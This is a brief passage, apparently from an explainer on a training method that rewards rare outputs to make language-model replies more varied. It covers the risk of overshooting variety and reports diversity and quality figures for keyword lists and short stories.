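A method that rewards rarity may even produce too much variety. Among ten thousand real people, many share common names, but the method has no information about how often each name should appear. If the manager's model wrote mostly short replies, the method would favor long ones until they were no longer unusual. That would suit a manager who wants equal numbers of each, but it would produce too many long replies for one who wants them only one time in ten.

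The researchers also asked for five keywords for a story with a given title. With the threshold at 30%, the keywords were 74.6% more diverse than after ordinary DPO, while the quality score fell by 6.4%. When the original Llama turned the keywords into one-paragraph stories, the gain in diversity was smaller, with 814 different words across 16 stories instead of 708. Raising the threshold to 50% increased this to 921 words but lowered the quality score from 0.160 to 0.153. The original model's own stories scored 0.161.
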